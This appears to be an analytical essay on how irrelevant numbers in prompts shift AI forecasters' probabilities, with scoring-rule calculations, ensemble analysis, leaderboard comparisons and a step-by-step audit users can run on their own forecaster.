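The Brier score treats a move from 2% to 7% the same as a move from 50% to 55%. The logarithmic score doesn't. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, measured in units called nats, and lower is better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected cost of forecasting *q* instead is:

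> Extra cost = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

| True probability | Forecast with anchor | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 nats |
| 2% | 7% | 0.0025 | 0.026 nats |
| 7% | 2% | 0.0025 | 0.039 nats |

The same 5-point rise adds about five times as much expected log loss when the true probability is 2% as when it is 50%. At 2%, a forecaster who says 7% loses 0.052 nats in the 98% of cases where the event doesn't happen. The forecaster gains 1.25 nats when it does happen, but that is too rare to make up for the losses. Lowering a forecast from a correct 7% to 2% adds even more expected loss, because the event happens more often and the forecaster loses 1.25 nats each time.

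Forecasts this extreme are common. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. The logarithmic score is the better guide for anyone who acts on the ratio between probabilities, such as an insurer.

### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a system averages *n* runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and a number in the prompt shifts all of them by *d*. The average then has an expected squared deviation from the unanchored forecast of:

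> Expected squared deviation = s² ÷ n + d²

With a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and a shift of 5, the variance plus the squared shift is 0.0036 + 0.0025 = 0.0061 for a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.00036 but leaves the shift unchanged, so the total falls only to about 0.0029. More runs cannot bring it below 0.0025. If the unanchored forecast is calibrated, these figures are also the expected increases in the Brier score.

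Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots in its spring 2026 tournament. They generally searched for news, forecast five times with the same prompt and submitted a combined answer. With five runs and the values above, the expected squared deviation would be 0.0032, and more than three-quarters of it would come from the shared shift.

Averaging would help if each run contained a different irrelevant number. If each number were equally likely to shift its run 5 points up or down, averaging ten runs would reduce the total to about 0.0006. Giving each run its own news search could help make the numbers vary, although a prominent number might turn up in every search.

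### Do different models cancel one another's errors?

Combining different models helps only if they respond differently to the number. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the usual formula, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)), though Spiro gives 1.3.

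The correlation overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose half of a set of questions resolve yes, and two models answer close to 50% on all of them, with unrelated random deviations of 10 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.96.

The average direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared problem. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points, which adds at least 0.012 to the Brier score. This bias would also make upward anchors more harmful. A 5-point upward shift would add another 0.0135 to the score, compared with 0.0025 if there were no bias, while a 5-point downward shift would improve the score by 0.0085. These models are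 old, and newer ones may not have the same bias.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested a larger group of 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The models had no search access. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A logistic regression that used 160 earlier questions to learn how to weight the models scored 0.241.

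The regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were more independent of the others' (a correlation of 0.48), and the weights had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 narrowly misses statistical significance. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

Negative weights could in principle cancel the effect of a shared anchor. If the anchor moves model A's forecast by 5 points and model B's by 10, the shifts cancel in twice A's forecast minus B's. But if each model's forecasts vary by 6 points between runs, the combination varies by more than 13. The builder also has to know in advance how strongly each model responds to the anchor. Douven's regression weights were fitted without deliberate anchors, so they don't show whether this would work.

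Taking the median forecast is a simpler protection when only some of the forecasters see the number. Metaculus does this to combine bots' forecasts on binary questions. If three bots in a team of ten read a misleading percentage, the median may barely move. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament included Grok in its group of models because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with the others'. That choice offers little protection if every model reads the same news summary.

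### Comparison with leaderboard gaps

An increase in Brier score can be compared with scores on a leaderboard only if the leaderboard uses the same scale. ForecastBench's adjusted score for market questions does, as Dominus explains. It is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. The market's score doesn't depend on the forecaster's answer, so a shift that adds 0.0025 to the forecaster's Brier score adds the same amount to the adjusted score.

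The table shows some differences in accuracy on ForecastBench's market questions as of August 2026. For each difference, it also gives the shift that would make a calibrated forecaster less accurate by the same amount if it affected every question. Cassi is a system from the company Cassi AI.

| Difference | Brier points | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's lead over superforecasters | 0.0047 | 6.9 points |
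| Advantage of the due-date price over the price ten days earlier | 0.0076 | 8.7 points |
| Superforecasters' lead over the due-date price | 0.0173 | 13.2 points |
| Improvement in baseline models when shown the earlier price | about 0.13 | about 36 points |

A uniform 5-point shift would therefore remove about half of Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. That lead is uncertain, because the superforecasters' score comes from only 57 questions asked in July 2024, and the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely.

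The published leaderboard uses a different scale, the Brier Index. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, explains that an uninformed guess scores 50% on this index and perfect forecasts score 100%. The index depends on the square root of the Brier score, so the same increase in Brier score lowers the index more for more accurate forecasters. An extra 0.0025 would lower Cassi's index from about 76.6 to 76.0, but would lower the index of a forecaster at 50 by only 0.25. The index also changes as ForecastBench adds questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although none of their forecasts changed.

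Metaculus compares two forecasters on a binary question by multiplying the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities by 100. Forecasting 55% when the true probability is 50% therefore lowers the score by 0.5 points on average, and forecasting 7% when it is 2% lowers it by 2.6. In the spring tournament, 63 of the 99 questions that both professionals and bots answered were binary. Forecasting 5 percentage points too high on all 63, with no change on the other questions, would lower the average score by about 0.3 points if the true probabilities were all 50%, and by about 1.7 if they were all 2%.

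The accuracy lost to a shared 5-point shift could therefore be as large as the professionals' lead over the best bots, which was 1.25 points in that tournament and, as Wilson reports, 0.26 in the next. But one tournament can't measure such small differences reliably. The 95% interval for the 1.25-point lead in spring ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37.

These comparisons also assume that every question contains a misleading number. If only one in five did, a 5-point shift would add 0.0005 to the average Brier score, too little to affect most rankings.

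### What follows for users

Average scores understate the problem when someone can choose the irrelevant number. Suppose a hotel in Porto will advertise in Leeds if the chance that Corvane Air opens its route is above 40%. A model with an anchoring index of 0.10 might answer 36% after reading an irrelevant 10%, and 44% after reading an irrelevant 90%. Whoever writes the background text could decide whether the hotel advertises by choosing which number to include, without writing anything false.

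Even a small shift can also lose more money to someone who exploits it than its effect on the Brier score suggests. If an event has a 50% chance and an anchor raises a trading bot's forecast to 55%, the bot may pay 55 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average. Reducing the shift from 5 points to 1 would cut the expected increase in Brier score to a twenty-fifth, but the loss per contract only to a fifth.

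This risk is likely to grow as more people write their own questions. Alexander points out that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, whereas anyone can ask an AI forecaster about almost anything. Most of those questions have no market price to compare with the answer.

Anchoring can also make answers to related questions inconsistent. Suppose a model forecasts that Tesla will deliver 350,000 vehicles, with a standard error of 50,000. That implies a 2.3% chance of more than 450,000 and the same chance of fewer than 250,000. If the model's estimate moves a third of the way towards the threshold in each question, the model will give about 9% for each. Someone who combined these answers would think the outcome was much less certain than the model's numeric forecast implies.

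Irrelevant numbers can reverse the order of two forecasts. In the same example, the chance of more than 390,000 deliveries is 21% and the chance of more than 400,000 is 16%. If one number lowers the first forecast by 3 points and another raises the second by 3, the model will rate the higher total as more likely. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* mentions a similar inconsistency, in which a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. If a bot traded on those forecasts, someone could sell it a contract on each party for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1 on the winner.

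Accuracy benchmarks don't reveal these problems if each question appears in only one form. Prophet Arena, for example, gives every model the same news and market prices for an event.

A forecaster can score well on a benchmark even if it depends completely on the prompt. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always repeated the market price shown by ForecastBench would score 70.93 on the Brier Index in August 2026, at least as high as 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. A model that adopted any percentage in its prompt would get the same score, but it would also repeat a percentage from a rumour that a user had pasted into the question.

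### An audit for a deployed forecaster

The protocol described earlier compares several ways of presenting a number. Someone who already relies on a forecaster can run a smaller test on their own questions:

1. Choose 50 unresolved questions typical of the forecaster's normal work. For each, write down the probability at which you would change your decision.

2. Save the full text that the forecaster receives, including any search results. Make two copies and add the same irrelevant sentence to both, with 10% in one and 90% in the other. An unrelated poll result in the news summary would be realistic.

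3. Collect five forecasts from each copy and two batches of five from the unchanged text, all in separate sessions. This takes 1,000 forecasts. If the system normally combines several runs into one answer, count each combined answer as one forecast.

4. For each question, subtract the average forecast with 10% from the average with 90%, and halve the result to get *h*. Then calculate the cost, where s² is the average variance between repeated forecasts from the same text:

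> Estimated Brier cost = average of h² − s² ÷ 10

5. Treat the shift as large enough to matter if the cost is above 0.001. That corresponds to about 3 points in each direction, or a fifth of Cassi's lead over the superforecasters. Calculate a 90% interval by resampling the questions, and add more questions if the interval includes 0.001.

6. Count the questions on which the 10% and 90% versions would lead to different decisions, and compare this with the number for the two unchanged batches. If there are at least three more, the shift matters even if the Brier cost is low. For forecasts below 10%, also check whether the 90% version raises the probability by half or more, since a rise from 2% to 4% adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score but doubles the estimated risk.

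7. If you change the prompt to reduce the shift, check that the forecaster still uses good evidence. Showing ForecastBench's baseline models the market price improved their Brier scores by about 50 times the cost of a 5-point shift, so removing every number could do far more harm than anchoring. Repeat the audit whenever the model or the prompt changes.

The limits of 0.001 and three decisions are judgements, and a user with more at stake should choose stricter ones. The s² ÷ 10 in the formula removes the part of h² that comes from random variation between runs. The estimate leaves out any movement that the two versions share, such as an effect of the added words, so the sentence could reduce accuracy by more than the estimate.

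Squaring the shift on each question before averaging prevents opposite shifts from cancelling out. Suppose forecasts made with the 90% anchor are on average only 3 points higher than those made with the 10% anchor, but the difference has a standard deviation of 12 points across questions. Using only the average, the estimated accuracy loss is about 0.0002. If repeated forecasts have a standard deviation of 6 points, the formula gives about 0.0035, well above the limit.
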